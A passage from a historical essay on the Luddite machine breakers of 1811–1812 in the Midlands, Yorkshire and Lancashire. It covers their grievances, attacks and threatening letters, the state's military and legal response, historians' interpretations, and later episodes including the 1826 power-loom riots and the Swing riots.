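| Main attacks | March–April 1811; October 1811–February 1812 | February–April 1812 | March–April 1812 |
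| Main trade | Framework knitters | Croppers | Handloom weavers, with spinners, miners and others |
| Machines | Stocking frames | Gig mills and shearing frames | Power looms |
| Main grievances | Pay cuts, frame rents, untrained labour, shoddy goods | Machines that replaced the cropper | Power looms, low piece rates, dear food |
| Usual method | Small disguised parties at night | Armed bands at night | Large crowds, often by day |

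Popular accounts of the Luddites often treat cloth finishers and weavers as one group. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a lesson for schools, includes a sworn statement by John Sykes, who worked for a cloth dresser at Linthwaite, near Huddersfield. One night in March 1812, thirty or more men with blackened faces came in and broke ten pairs of his master's shears and a brushing machine. The teaching notes suggest using the statement to discuss how power looms affected skilled weavers, but Sykes's master finished cloth, and Sykes did not mention a loom.

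### Petitions, laws and war

Workers in all three trades had asked Parliament for protection before 1811. In the late 1770s framework knitters petitioned for a law to regulate their wages and limit the number of apprentices. When the bill failed, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, crowds sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosiery manufacturer who had given evidence against the knitters, and destroyed about 300 of his frames. In 1788 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation.

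Two Tudor laws protected the croppers, at least on paper. One, passed under Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century, banned the gig mill, according to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004). The other barred woollen manufacturers from hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. The croppers wanted magistrates to enforce these laws, while the large manufacturers wanted Parliament to repeal them. After inquiries in 1803 and 1806, Parliament repealed them in 1809, so the croppers had no legal case against shearing frames when the machines began to arrive in large numbers.

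Cotton weavers wanted a minimum wage, but Parliament rejected a bill for one in 1808. Weavers held mass meetings in Manchester, where soldiers shot two of them dead and arrested thirty, according to Griffin. A strike then won a 20 per cent rise, but employers cut wages again when trade slackened in late 1810. Some weavers doubted that either Parliament or the employers could help. The National Archives reproduce a handbill of May 1808 in which a meeting at Royton, near Manchester, blamed the war for the distress and advised other weavers to go back to work.

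The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions from bargaining collectively, as Navickas notes in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*. Unions survived in secret, but anyone who openly led a strike risked prosecution.

The war then took away much of the work. From 1807 the British government issued the Orders in Council to blockade ports under French control. The United States retaliated by restricting trade with Britain, an important customer for both Lancashire cottons and Yorkshire woollens. A meeting of Yorkshire merchants and manufacturers in April 1812 heard that more than £1 million worth of cloth lay unsold in warehouses (Randall, *Engines of Mischief*, 2006). The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were also poor. Wheat reached 126s. a quarter in May 1812, double the average of the 1790s (Navickas, *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*).

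### Stocking frames in the East Midlands

By 1811 the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old. A skilled knitter shaped each stocking on the frame, which the trade called full-fashioned work. A wide frame made a broad, flat piece of knitting that could be cut into stocking shapes and sewn up the back. These "cut-ups" were cheaper and took much less skill. Knitters had made pantaloons and other goods on wide frames for years without dispute, but they objected when hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, began using the frames for stockings. The knitters thought this would ruin the trade's reputation as well as their pay.

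They had other complaints. Some employers used "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship, and some paid in goods instead of money. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the weekly rent whether or not they had work. Randall adds that people outside the trade had bought frames as an investment and rented them out, which brought in more knitters and helped push pay down.

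Robert Baker, a London magistrate whom the government sent to Nottingham, reported that the trouble began when a fifth of the knitters in many places were out of work and some hosiers employed them at reduced rates. Hosiers who still paid the full rate were then undersold in London. In a letter of February 1812, held by the National Archives, Baker wrote that anger at the hosiers who underpaid had been the "leading feature" throughout. His account is good evidence because his job was to stop the frame breakers and he had no reason to make excuses for them.

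In the first protests, in February 1811, knitters at Arnold, a village north of Nottingham, broke into workshops and disabled frames that were making cut-ups by removing their jack-wires, which did no lasting damage. Griffin says the knitters left the wires in local churches as security for the owners' good behaviour. On 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham to complain about their pay, and left quietly after the magistrates called out troops. Later that day a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty or sixty frames. After two more weeks of attacks, the hosiers agreed to recommend the old prices for full-fashioned work, and by the summer the frame breaking had stopped.

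The agreement broke down in the autumn as trade got worse. On 10 November a party attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead. The others forced their way in and smashed the furniture and all the wide frames, but left the ordinary frames alone. Over the following weeks, frame breakers also began to destroy ordinary frames if the hosier paid reduced prices, and sometimes if women worked them. They went out in small groups with their faces blackened, posted guards at the doors and fired a gun to signal danger or retreat.

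Not every attack fits this pattern. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, near Nottingham. According to a reward poster, all five had been working at the full price, and Ball's workmen certified that they had no complaint against him. They may have signed to please their employer, but Baker also knew of attacks for which nobody could find a motive.

The knitters continued to negotiate. In November some hosiers raised the pay for black silk stockings by 6d. a pair, and the workmen published their thanks and listed the firms that had agreed. But nobody could make the whole trade keep to an agreement, and a hosier who ignored it could undersell the rest. On 1 February 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that frame breakers had destroyed nearly a hundred frames in the previous seven days.

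Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, counted 151 reported incidents in the East Midlands during the two main periods, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Most were in villages. The town of Nottingham had about a quarter of Nottinghamshire's frames but only 16 of the county's 123 episodes of frame breaking.

The attacks died down in February and March, as the government sent troops and made frame breaking a capital offence. In April two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a hosier. People said he had cut the pay of two women and, when they complained, told them to tell Ned Ludd.

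Smaller outbreaks continued for several years. The last large attack was at Loughborough in Leicestershire, where John Heathcoat had installed a new type of lace-making machine. During the slump after the war, his firm cut wages by a third. On 28 June 1816 sixteen men led by James Towle broke into the factory and destroyed more than fifty of the new machines. The courts were still dealing with the case in April 1817, which is probably why Binfield dates the end of Luddism to that month.

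### Gig mills and shearing frames in Yorkshire

A cropper's shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, and learning to cut cloth evenly with them took years. Binfield writes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand cropping but needed much less skill and experience. A manufacturer who used a gig mill to raise the cloth's surface and a shearing frame to cut it hardly needed croppers.

Large manufacturers were among the first to install shearing frames in large numbers. William Horsfall had them at Ottiwells mill, west of Huddersfield, in 1807. William Cartwright (not the Cartwright who invented the power loom) put them in his mill at Rawfolds, near Heckmondwike, a couple of years later. Most cloth dressers had much smaller businesses. When trade slumped, they could not compete with the large mills by finishing cloth by hand, and Randall says many reluctantly bought frames too.

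On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces broke into a dressing shop at Marsh, near Huddersfield, and smashed the shearing frames. They then did the same at Crosland Moor. Afterwards the leader called the roll by number instead of name, and the men fired their pistols and marched away.

During March they attacked many of the small shops around Huddersfield and some near Leeds. At Honley, a dresser named James Brook had already taken his shearing frame apart to avoid trouble. The Luddites smashed the parts but left the rest of his shears undamaged. They were less careful elsewhere, breaking hand shears at Linthwaite and tearing up eighteen pieces of fine machine-dressed cloth at one Leeds workshop.

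By early April most small masters had either lost their frames or taken them down. This left the large mills, which were much harder to attack. On 9 April about three hundred men got into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield, and did about £700 of damage.

Two nights later they went to Rawfolds. Cartwright was expecting them. He had put up a barrier of flagstones at the windows, so that the defenders could fire from behind it, and soldiers slept in the mill. The Luddites attacked the main doors with sledgehammers and then axes, while Cartwright and the soldiers shot at them. They had almost broken through when they gave up. They left behind two wounded men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, who both died. People found trails of blood up to three miles from the mill. (Some accounts give the date as 11 April and others as 12 April.)

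The killing of William Horsfall was separate from the attack on Rawfolds. On 18 April somebody shot at Cartwright on the road from Huddersfield and missed. Ten days later gunmen shot Horsfall dead as he rode home from Huddersfield market. He was a leading member of the committee that local manufacturers had formed against the Luddites, though he had not helped defend Rawfolds. He had fortified his own mill with cannon, and people claimed he had said he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

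After these events the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for guns. Fear spread to people who had nothing to do with the woollen trade. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary that his neighbours were dismantling their threshing machines because of a rumour. Tomlinson thought this foolish, but one Saturday he stood guard over his grain stacks with a gun until nearly one in the morning, and nobody came. Navickas found one threshing machine in the district that was probably burned on purpose, at Soothill on 10 May.

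### Power looms in Lancashire and Cheshire

Handloom weavers had opposed power looms from the beginning. Binfield says that weavers destroyed two dozen of Edmund Cartwright's looms at Manchester in 1792, though other accounts say only that the mill burned down in suspicious circumstances. By 1812 a few large mills around Stockport, Manchester and Bolton were weaving coarse calico by power. There was only about one power loom for every ninety handloom weavers, so the machines had not yet taken much work. The weavers were trying to stop the machine before it spread, and they asked manufacturers to limit its use, without success.

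On 20 March men attacked the Stockport mill of William Radcliffe, whose team had developed the dressing machine. They broke the windows and threw lighted torches inside, but the fire did not take hold.

The next riot was about politics. In early April Manchester's Tories called a meeting at the Exchange to congratulate the Prince Regent on keeping the existing government. They cancelled it for fear of violence, but a large crowd of opponents came anyway and wrecked the building. Some then attacked a mill that people believed had power looms or similar machinery.

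On 13 April spinners from Stockport marched to Macclesfield with miners and carters from nearby villages and seized food. The next day a crowd in Stockport broke the windows of the power-loom mills and their owners' houses. More than 3,000 people then forced their way into Goodair's mill at Edgley, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Over the following days, two men in women's clothes, who called themselves General Ludd's wives, led crowds around the district demanding food and money.

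On 20 April a crowd attacked Daniel Burton and Sons' mill at Middleton. Men inside fired on them and mortally wounded five. The attackers came back the next day with armed miners and an effigy of General Ludd. They could not get into the mill, so they burned Burton's house. Randall identifies seven people who died in the fighting with troops as two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. A few days later the firm announced that it would stop using its power looms.

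The worst damage was at Westhoughton, near Bolton, on 24 April. Soldiers had gone there after hearing of an attack, found no rioters and left. A crowd then broke the mill's windows, threw in heaps of straw and set fire to them. The mill contained about 170 power looms, roughly 7 per cent of the country's total, and the loss came to more than £6,000.

Randall names about eight mills in the region that people attacked because of their machinery. The attackers destroyed looms at only two, Edgley and Westhoughton. Even if he missed several mills, there were far fewer attacks on power looms than on stocking frames.

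Some machine breakers in the region were concerned about spinning rather than looms. Binfield found papers from the Home Office and from McConnell, Kennedy and Company, a firm of cotton spinners, that show Luddites defending the spinning trade.

An opponent of the Luddites, signing himself "An Old Weaver", argued in a Manchester handbill addressed to "Fellow Weavers" that cheaper weaving would sell more cloth and so create more work for spinners. He claimed that four times as many spinners and weavers had jobs as before machines came in. Machine spinning had brought more work for handloom weavers, but a machine that did the weaving was unlikely to do the same. The writer compared anyone who lost work in this way to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge.

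### Who was Ned Ludd?

According to the usual story, Ned Ludd was a framework knitter's apprentice who knitted his stockings too loosely. When told to "square his needles", which meant adjusting the frame, he flattened them with a hammer. Randall places him in Nottinghamshire, while Griffin says he broke frames at Leicester in 1779 and that his name became local slang for a machine breaker. Neither gives any evidence from his lifetime.

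A clumsy apprentice was an odd choice of hero, and Randall thinks the knitters were partly making fun of themselves. A song from the winter of 1811–12 compared Ludd with Robin Hood, and some letters in his name gave their address as "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". The joke was also useful because anyone could write as General Ludd without revealing who he was, and an employer could not tell whether the writer had an army behind him or was alone.

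The knitters used Ned Ludd's name to mock official language. In December 1811 Nottingham's corporation had a secret committee with about £2,000 to offer as rewards. A reply in Ludd's name, reproduced in the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened death to anyone who gave information to the "Corporation Silley Committee" and to any constable who made enquiries. Randall notes that Ludd soon offered his own £2,000 reward for information about people who spread false rumours about the frame breakers.

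Newspapers made the name Ludd famous, and people used it far from Nottingham. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire manufacturer received a letter signed "E. LUD" from his fifteen-year-old employee Thomas Gardner, who threatened fire unless his employer raised wages. That September, two women who led a food riot in Nottingham became known as Madam Ludd and Lady Ludd.

The spread of the name therefore does not prove that the three movements had a common organisation. They did have some contact. Randall accepts reports that delegates from the Midlands visited workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire in early 1812, and a spy at Huddersfield seized a letter to "General Ludd, junior" from a man who called himself Peter Plush, secretary to General Ludd senior at Nottingham. But workers in dispute had often asked other trades for support. In Nottingham, Baker constantly looked for signs that outsiders were encouraging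 the frame breakers, and found none.

### What the letters demanded

In the spring of 1812 three employers, one in each region, received threatening letters that Randall prints together.

George Rowbottom, a hosier at Eastwood, near Nottingham, was giving out work below the agreed price. Someone wrote to tell him that knitters in four nearby places would take work only if it was "full price full fashion" and the proper size. The writer did not ask him to get rid of any machines. But if Rowbottom gave out any other kind of work, he would "work this frame" with a rope round his neck, and the writer drew a gallows in the middle of the sentence.

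The letter to Mr Smith, a dresser near Holmfirth in Yorkshire, demanded only that he pull down his "detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the next week. If he refused, the writer threatened, at least 300 men would come to destroy the frames, and would also burn his buildings for putting them to the trouble. The writer signed as clerk to the "Army of Redressers", probably a pun, since croppers were also called cloth dressers.

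He then told Smith that the attacks had begun because the Prince Regent had kept Spencer Perceval's government, which left no hope of improvement. The Regent did this in February 1812, the month when machine breaking began around Huddersfield. But croppers at Leeds had already met in January and resolved to smash the frames, so the Regent's decision cannot have been the original reason.

The third letter went to Thomas Garside of Stockport, who spun yarn and prepared warps for power looms. The writer, "General Justice", gave Garside seven days to remove his dressing machines or lose the factory. The writer apologised for the threat, because other "Industrious Masters" rented parts of the building and he did not want to hurt them. But he and his friends were determined to destroy "both Dressing Machines and Steam looms". The dressing machines were a good target because, if Allen's model of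 a mill is right, few power looms of 1812 could have made a profit without them.

Knitters also issued a longer declaration on 1 January 1812, which Marxists Internet Archive reprints as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. They claimed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made goods in a "fraudulent and deceitful manner". They declared the Act of 1788 void because, they said, its promoters had deceived Parliament. The frames they threatened to break included lace frames whose owners did not pay the rates agreed in 1809 or 1810, silk frames that made substandard work, and any frame whose operator was not paid in coin. Owners could save their frames by changing the rates, goods or method of payment that the knitters objected to.

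### Bargaining, custom or rebellion?

Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". His paper *The machine breakers* (1952) distinguishes people who broke a machine to put pressure on its owner from people who wanted to get rid of the machine. Breaking machines to put pressure on owners made good sense in a trade where people worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund. A broken frame cost the hosier money, and no strikebreaker could use it. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm by refusing to work for it. Most firms, however, controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and he thought breaking those frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the firms.

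This describes the Midlands very well, where the knitters named a price, spared some of the frames that met it and thanked the hosiers who agreed. It does not describe Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted the frames gone and no pay rise would have satisfied them. The Stockport and Westhoughton crowds also wanted to destroy the machines themselves, though some of the other damage in Lancashire was part of ordinary food riots.

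Roberts thinks historians have made the Midlands movement sound too much like a peaceful trade union. Just under a quarter of the incidents he collected were something other than frame breaking, and half of those were arson. From October 1811 to February 1812 he counted seventeen cases of arson and only fourteen threatening letters. Unions were strong in Nottingham, but they were not central in the villages, where most of the frame breaking happened. Hobsbawm pointed out that burning an employer's haystack could be a form of bargaining, but some victims were farmers, millers and corn dealers, who did not set knitters' pay. Roberts is probably right that anger about food prices played a part, though he admits the evidence is only suggestive.

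E. P. Thompson explained Luddism as a defence of trade custom. In a passage that Randall quotes, he placed it at the "crisis-point" when Parliament was abandoning the old laws that protected workers and leaving wages to the market. The croppers are his best example, because Parliament had repealed their laws only three years earlier. His explanation also suits the knitters, who had a charter and agreed prices. The cotton weavers had fewer old laws to defend, but they too had asked Parliament, without success, to regulate their trade. In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson wrote that he wanted to rescue people such as "the Luddite cropper" from the "enormous condescension of posterity", and to judge their aims by their own experience.

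Thompson also thought Luddism was close to becoming a revolution, with a political underground behind it. This is harder to prove because much of the evidence comes from spies, who often contradicted one another. Spies for Colonel Fletcher, a Bolton magistrate, told him that 823 weavers had sworn the Luddite oath and that about 250 had weapons. Other informants, who were weavers themselves, said the weavers' committees had only limited links with radicals. Oaths of secrecy were also not new, as croppers in Yorkshire and the West Country had sworn similar ones when they joined their union.

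Malcolm Thomis, in a 1970 book that Randall quotes, argued that Luddites were simply people who broke machines as a deliberate policy, not revolutionaries, food rioters or trade unionists. This definition fits most of the attacks in Nottinghamshire and the early ones in Yorkshire, but it fits Stockport poorly, because people who had rioted over food there attacked looms the next day. Randall also doubts that frame breakers and trade unionists were different people. In April 1812 more than 10,000 people signed a framework knitters' petition to Parliament within days, and the same communities had refused for months to inform on the frame breakers.

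The historian John Dinwiddy took a position between these two. He found that trade disputes and radical politics became entangled in the later stages of Luddism in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, but saw no sign of this in the East Midlands. This fits the events of 1811 and 1812. In Yorkshire, arms raids multiplied after the defeat at Rawfolds, and in July an old radical, the hatter John Baines, swore in a government spy at Halifax. Some people in the Midlands did rebel later, in June 1817, when about two hundred knitters, stonemasons and labourers marched from Pentrich and nearby villages in Derbyshire towards Nottingham, expecting the country to rise. But that was a political revolt, and a government spy had encouraged it.

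Binfield compared the language of the letters and found similar regional differences. Writers in the Midlands appealed to their charter and to custom. Writers in Yorkshire first threatened employers, and later the magistrates and the government. Those in the north-west drew on petitions, economic argument and radical politics, and made more threats. The letters are an incomplete guide because they come from people who could write, and a writer like Thomas Gardner might speak only for himself.

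Binfield thinks the cotton workers' language was so mixed because their industry was new and they lacked a shared tradition. Randall disagrees, because the cotton weavers had run a large petition campaign and a strike in 1808, and no other group of weavers had as much recent experience of acting together. He thinks they gave up appealing to custom because the magistrates, many of them now manufacturers, had stopped listening.

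## How the state answered machine breaking, and what the breaking achieved

In the winter of 1811–12 Nottingham had soldiers, constables and £2,000 to spend on rewards, but hardly anyone would inform on the frame breakers. The government responded by sending more troops, using more spies and making frame breaking punishable by death.

### Soldiers and spies

By May 1812 General Maitland had about 7,000 men in and around Manchester, while other generals had 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. These figures, from Randall, total slightly more than the 12,000 that historians often give. Local militia brought the total to perhaps 35,000. The popular claim that this army was larger than the one Wellington took to fight the French in Portugal and Spain refers to the force he first took out in 1808. By 1812 he commanded far more men.

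Soldiers could do little against small groups who could smash a frame and be home before anyone raised the alarm. They were much better at guarding large mills, which helps explain why attacks on mills had almost stopped by the end of April.

Maitland wanted to frighten people as well as protect property. He marched his whole force through Manchester, which took three days. Captain Raynes of the Stirlingshire militia hid with his men in the hills by day and hunted for armed gangs at night. Magistrates had suspects dragged from their beds and questioned them so harshly that Randall thinks they probably tortured some.

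Maitland also recruited spies, but the croppers were difficult to infiltrate because a newcomer had to prove that he could finish cloth. He looked for West Country cloth finishers who would spy for him but found none. Infiltration became easier once the Luddites began to swear in men from other trades.

In the autumn the authorities offered a pardon to people in Lancashire who had taken illegal oaths. About thirty-two coal miners came forward, but they seem to have had no connection with Luddism.

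### What the Frame Breaking Act covered

Parliament's *Protection of Stocking Frames* Act of 1788 already allowed judges to transport frame breakers for up to fourteen years. Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, which became law on 20 March 1812, set the death penalty for:

- forcing a way into a building to destroy frames or the goods on them
- destroying stockings, lace or other knitted goods on the frame
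- breaking stocking frames, lace frames or the tools used with them
- breaking machinery in mills that prepared or spun yarn for the stocking and lace trades

The Act also imposed duties on knitters who had somebody else's frame at home, as most did. If anyone broke it, the knitter had to tell the owner within 24 hours, provided the owner or an agent lived within twelve miles. The knitter also had to go to a magistrate within 48 hours and answer questions on oath. Those who failed to do so could be fined and imprisoned. The Act was due to expire on 1 March 1814.

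This law does not mention power looms, although some websites say it protected them, or the shearing frames that the Yorkshire Luddites broke. The National Archives' *Record revealed* also overstates the law's scope in saying that machine breaking itself became a capital crime.

Prosecutors in the north had an older law, an Act of 1769 that set the death penalty for rioters who demolished any mill or began to demolish one. Luddite Bicentenary's *22nd July 1812* (2012) reprints a newspaper report of a trial at York under the Act. According to the prosecution, smashing windows was enough if the attackers meant to go on and demolish the building, and everyone who was there to support them was equally guilty.

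Parliament changed the penalty for frame breaking twice more. In 1813 a second *Frame Breaking Act* replaced death with transportation, and in 1817 the *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames* Act brought the death penalty back. The *Malicious Injuries to Property (England) Act 1827* replaced many older laws on damage to property and named looms and other weaving machinery.

| Act | What it protected | Heaviest penalty |
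|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Any mill, against rioters | Death |
| 1788 | Stocking frames | 14 years' transportation |
| 1812 | Stocking and lace frames | Death |
| 1813 | Stocking and lace frames | Transportation for life |
| 1817 | Stocking and lace frames | Death |
| 1827 | Looms and other textile machines | Transportation for life, or death if rioters destroyed them |

### Byron's argument

On 27 February 1812 the poet Lord Byron, who had an estate in Nottinghamshire, used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the frame-breaking bill. According to Hansard, he blamed the attacks on extreme poverty, which he traced to the long war, and asked for an inquiry into the complaints of both workers and masters. He mocked the soldiers for marching from village to village and arriving only in time to collect pieces of the broken frames.

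Byron's best argument was practical. People had refused to inform on frame breakers when the penalty was transportation, so they were unlikely to inform when it was death. Even if the authorities caught a starving man, he said, they would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" to convict him.

Lord Liverpool, who became prime minister that June, defended the bill. He agreed that the main difficulty was catching offenders, but thought the fear of death would deter people whom lesser punishments had not. He argued that the duty to report broken frames would help find the rest, and that Parliament could review the law when it expired. Lord Holland answered that fear of the new law was already making offenders harder to catch. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, gave the government the same warning. His informants had told him they would stop helping if their evidence could lead to a hanging.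 Coldham was trying to catch the frame breakers, so his warning is stronger evidence than Byron's speech.

Byron was less reliable about the machines. He told the Lords that the new frames let one man do the work of many, but the knitters mainly complained about low pay and shoddy goods, and the wide frames had been in use for years. King's Collections' *Byron’s ‘Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill’* reprints his satirical poem about the bill, in which he calls the frame breakers "Weavers", so people were already confusing the two trades in March 1812.

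Courts made little direct use of the Act. At the Nottingham assizes that March, judges had to apply the 1788 law because the attacks had come before the new one. They sentenced two men to fourteen years' transportation and three to seven. Randall thinks the Act frightened people and, along with the extra troops, helped to quieten the Midlands. Its effect was probably small, because the attacks were dying down before it became law.

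### The trials

The government set up special courts to try rioters without waiting for the next assizes. In a letter reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary (2012), an official reported that the court at Chester had sentenced 15 of its 47 prisoners to death by the end of May 1812. At Lancaster, according to Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots*, a court sentenced four men to death for burning the Westhoughton mill. They were hanged on 13 June, along with four prisoners who had stolen food during the riots.

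Juries acquitted some of the accused. In May a Lancaster jury convicted seven men in a case about an illegal oath at Bolton and acquitted the others. In August a much larger group stood trial on the same charge, numbering thirty-eight according to the title of Court of Exchequer's *A Correct report of the proceedings on the trial of thirty-eight men*. The jury acquitted them all.

James Oldroyd stood trial at York in July for the attack on Rawfolds mill. Several people had heard him boast in a public house that he had been there. But he had been drinking, his surgeon said he had been too ill to go out, and a woman who slept in his house said he had been in bed all night. The jury acquitted him without leaving the jury box.

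By the time a special court sat at York in January 1813, the government had better evidence, because two accomplices had agreed to testify and went free. Byron had not allowed for accomplices testifying. They could be hanged too, so they had a strong reason to talk, even if an ordinary neighbour might keep quiet to save a man from hanging.

The court sent seventeen men to the gallows, none of them for breaking a machine. Three had murdered William Horsfall, and they died first. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013) reprints the judge's remarks to the other fourteen. Five had taken part in the attack on Rawfolds mill, which the attackers never got inside, and nine had robbed houses of guns, money or other goods.

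The judge called their belief that machinery harmed workers "a strange delusion". He sentenced six more men to seven years' transportation for giving or assisting with illegal oaths, and told John Baines that, under a new law, the same act would have been a capital crime two days later. He sentenced John Lumb to death, but Lumb received a pardon on condition of transportation for life. Prosecutors dropped their cases against thirteen others.

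According to Randall, historians generally agree that these executions ended the threat from the Luddites. The executions may well have discouraged raids for arms in Yorkshire, but most of the machine breaking there had stopped eight months earlier, and frame breakers in the Midlands were active again within a few years.

### Did the knitters get better pay?

The Midlands knitters gained the most from machine breaking, though not for long. Within weeks, the first attacks won an agreement to restore the old prices, but neither that agreement nor the one of November 1811 lasted. In December the hosiers offered to consider the knitters' proposals if the violence stopped, and a Nottingham newspaper printed the price list of 1805. Attacks fell for a while, then increased again when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement.

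In 1812 the knitters set up a committee to campaign for a law that would bind every hosier. A bill to regulate the trade reached the House of Lords after the Commons had removed much of it, and the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would propose such a principle again.

Randall thinks continuing violence helped the hosiers defeat the bill. That seems likely, but the knitters might have lost anyway, since Parliament had refused the cotton weavers a minimum wage in 1808, before the Luddites existed.

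### Did the croppers delay the shearing frame?

Randall says the small Yorkshire cloth dressers who had lost or taken down their shearing frames did not try to put them back. But the large mills kept theirs, so the croppers still had to compete with cheaper machine-finished cloth.

Any delay caused by machine breaking was short. According to figures from the time quoted by Thompson, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and the number of shears worked by machine rose from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work in 1817 and another 1,445 had only some. The figures probably came from people arguing the croppers' case, but even if they are exaggerated, they suggest that the croppers had lost most of their bargaining power within five years of the attacks.

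### Did attacks delay the power loom?

The best case for a long delay comes from before the Luddites. In 1790 Robert Grimshaw built a steam-powered weaving mill at Knott Mill in Manchester, and it burned down soon afterwards. The Victorian writers Harland and Wilkinson, quoted in Songs from the Age of Steam, say he had contracted to use 500 of Edmund Cartwright's looms and had installed 30. Others say he had 24 and planned for 400. Randall dates the fire to 1791 and cites a newspaper from that March. If that citation is correct, the 1792 date in Songs from the Age of Steam is wrong.

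Grimshaw had received anonymous letters threatening to destroy the mill, so the fire was probably arson. Harland and Wilkinson say that it stopped him from building a second mill and discouraged others, and that nobody tried power looms in Manchester again for sixteen years.

The fire probably explains only a small part of that gap. Cartwright had already failed to make his own mill profitable, and the dressing machine did not arrive until 1803. Despite the fire, Horrocks was running power looms at Stockport, a few miles away, by 1800. A manufacturer with a profitable loom would have had good reason to risk a fire, or to build outside Manchester.

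The attacks of 1812 had even less effect. Daniel Burton's firm gave up its looms, but Randall finds that the weavers won no wider concession. By 1820 Britain had almost six times as many power looms as in 1813.

A much larger attack came in April 1826, during the slump that left many hand weavers in east Lancashire without work. From 24 April crowds went from town to town, and within a few days destroyed more than 1,000 power looms at 21 mills. The Open University describes the rioters as disciplined people who wanted to destroy the looms without harming anyone or damaging other property. Many local people sympathised. At Chorley women carried stones to the rioters under their aprons, and those arrested at Blackburn included a butcher, a confectioner and even some power-loom weavers. One group of soldiers gave their sandwiches to the crowd. But at Chatterton, when about 3,000 people refused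 to leave, troops shot six of them dead.

According to the National Library of Scotland, a court at Lancaster sentenced 35 men and 7 women to death for destroying power looms, but none were executed. Most went to prison, and ten were transported for life. The judge acknowledged that the weavers had been in great distress.

Some manufacturers then agreed to pay hand weavers a standard rate, though they admitted it was a "starvation" wage. Other firms paid less and undercut them, as Nottingham's hosiers had done fifteen years earlier. The manufacturers who kept to the agreement asked William Huskisson, President of the Board of Trade, to set a legal minimum wage. He refused, calling it a "vain and hazardous attempt" to regulate the price of labour by law.

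The loss of a thousand looms was serious for the mills concerned, but it was at most about 7 per cent of the country's power looms, and probably much less because the total had grown since 1820. By 1832 Britain had about 100,000 power looms.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers started the next great wave of machine breaking. From August 1830 they smashed threshing machines, burned farm property and sent threats signed "Captain Swing". Threshing, or beating the grain out of the ears, was their main winter work, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

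Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used these riots to test whether labour-saving machines cause unrest. They searched farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers for threshing machines, and compared the results with a list of more than 3,000 riots and other incidents. Their data cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Parishes with no recorded machine had a 13.6 per cent chance of a riot, while those with at least one had a 26.1 per cent chance.

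This comparison could mislead because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrument, meaning a factor that affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no other influence on riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer threshing machines and fewer riots in 1830, but before that year they had been about as peaceful as other parishes.

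With region and other differences taken into account, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

The paper's estimates are between 6.4 and 6.6 riots per machine, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple regression. The larger estimates are convincing evidence that machines led to riots, but a poor guide to how many. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at 6.5 riots per machine, machines would account for 0.40 riots per parish, which is more than happened.

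The likely reason is that the data miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the effect of each machine was probably closer to 0.7 riots.

Caprettini and Voth also divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, perhaps because labourers who lost their winter work could find jobs in town. This result is less certain because the soil method works poorly with smaller groups of parishes. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where labourers could once keep a cow or a few sheep.

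The study bears only indirectly on the Luddites. Threshing machines took work directly from labourers, so the closest comparison is with the Yorkshire croppers, whereas the Nottinghamshire knitters mostly objected to how employers used a machine and what they paid. The finding about nearby jobs should also be applied to the Luddites with care, because they lived in manufacturing districts and a slump had hit several local trades at once in 1812.

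The Swing rioters may have delayed machinery more successfully. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could give up a threshing machine fairly easily because labour was cheap and they had all winter to thresh by hand, whereas a mill owner who gave up power looms had to compete with mills that kept them. But the courts punished the labourers severely, passing 252 death sentences, although most of those condemned were not executed.

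### Wage boards and unions

Machine breaking got Parliament's attention but brought workers almost no help. In June 1812 the government withdrew the Orders in Council, which had damaged trade with America, after merchants and manufacturers had campaigned against them for months. The riots probably did no more than strengthen the campaigners' case.

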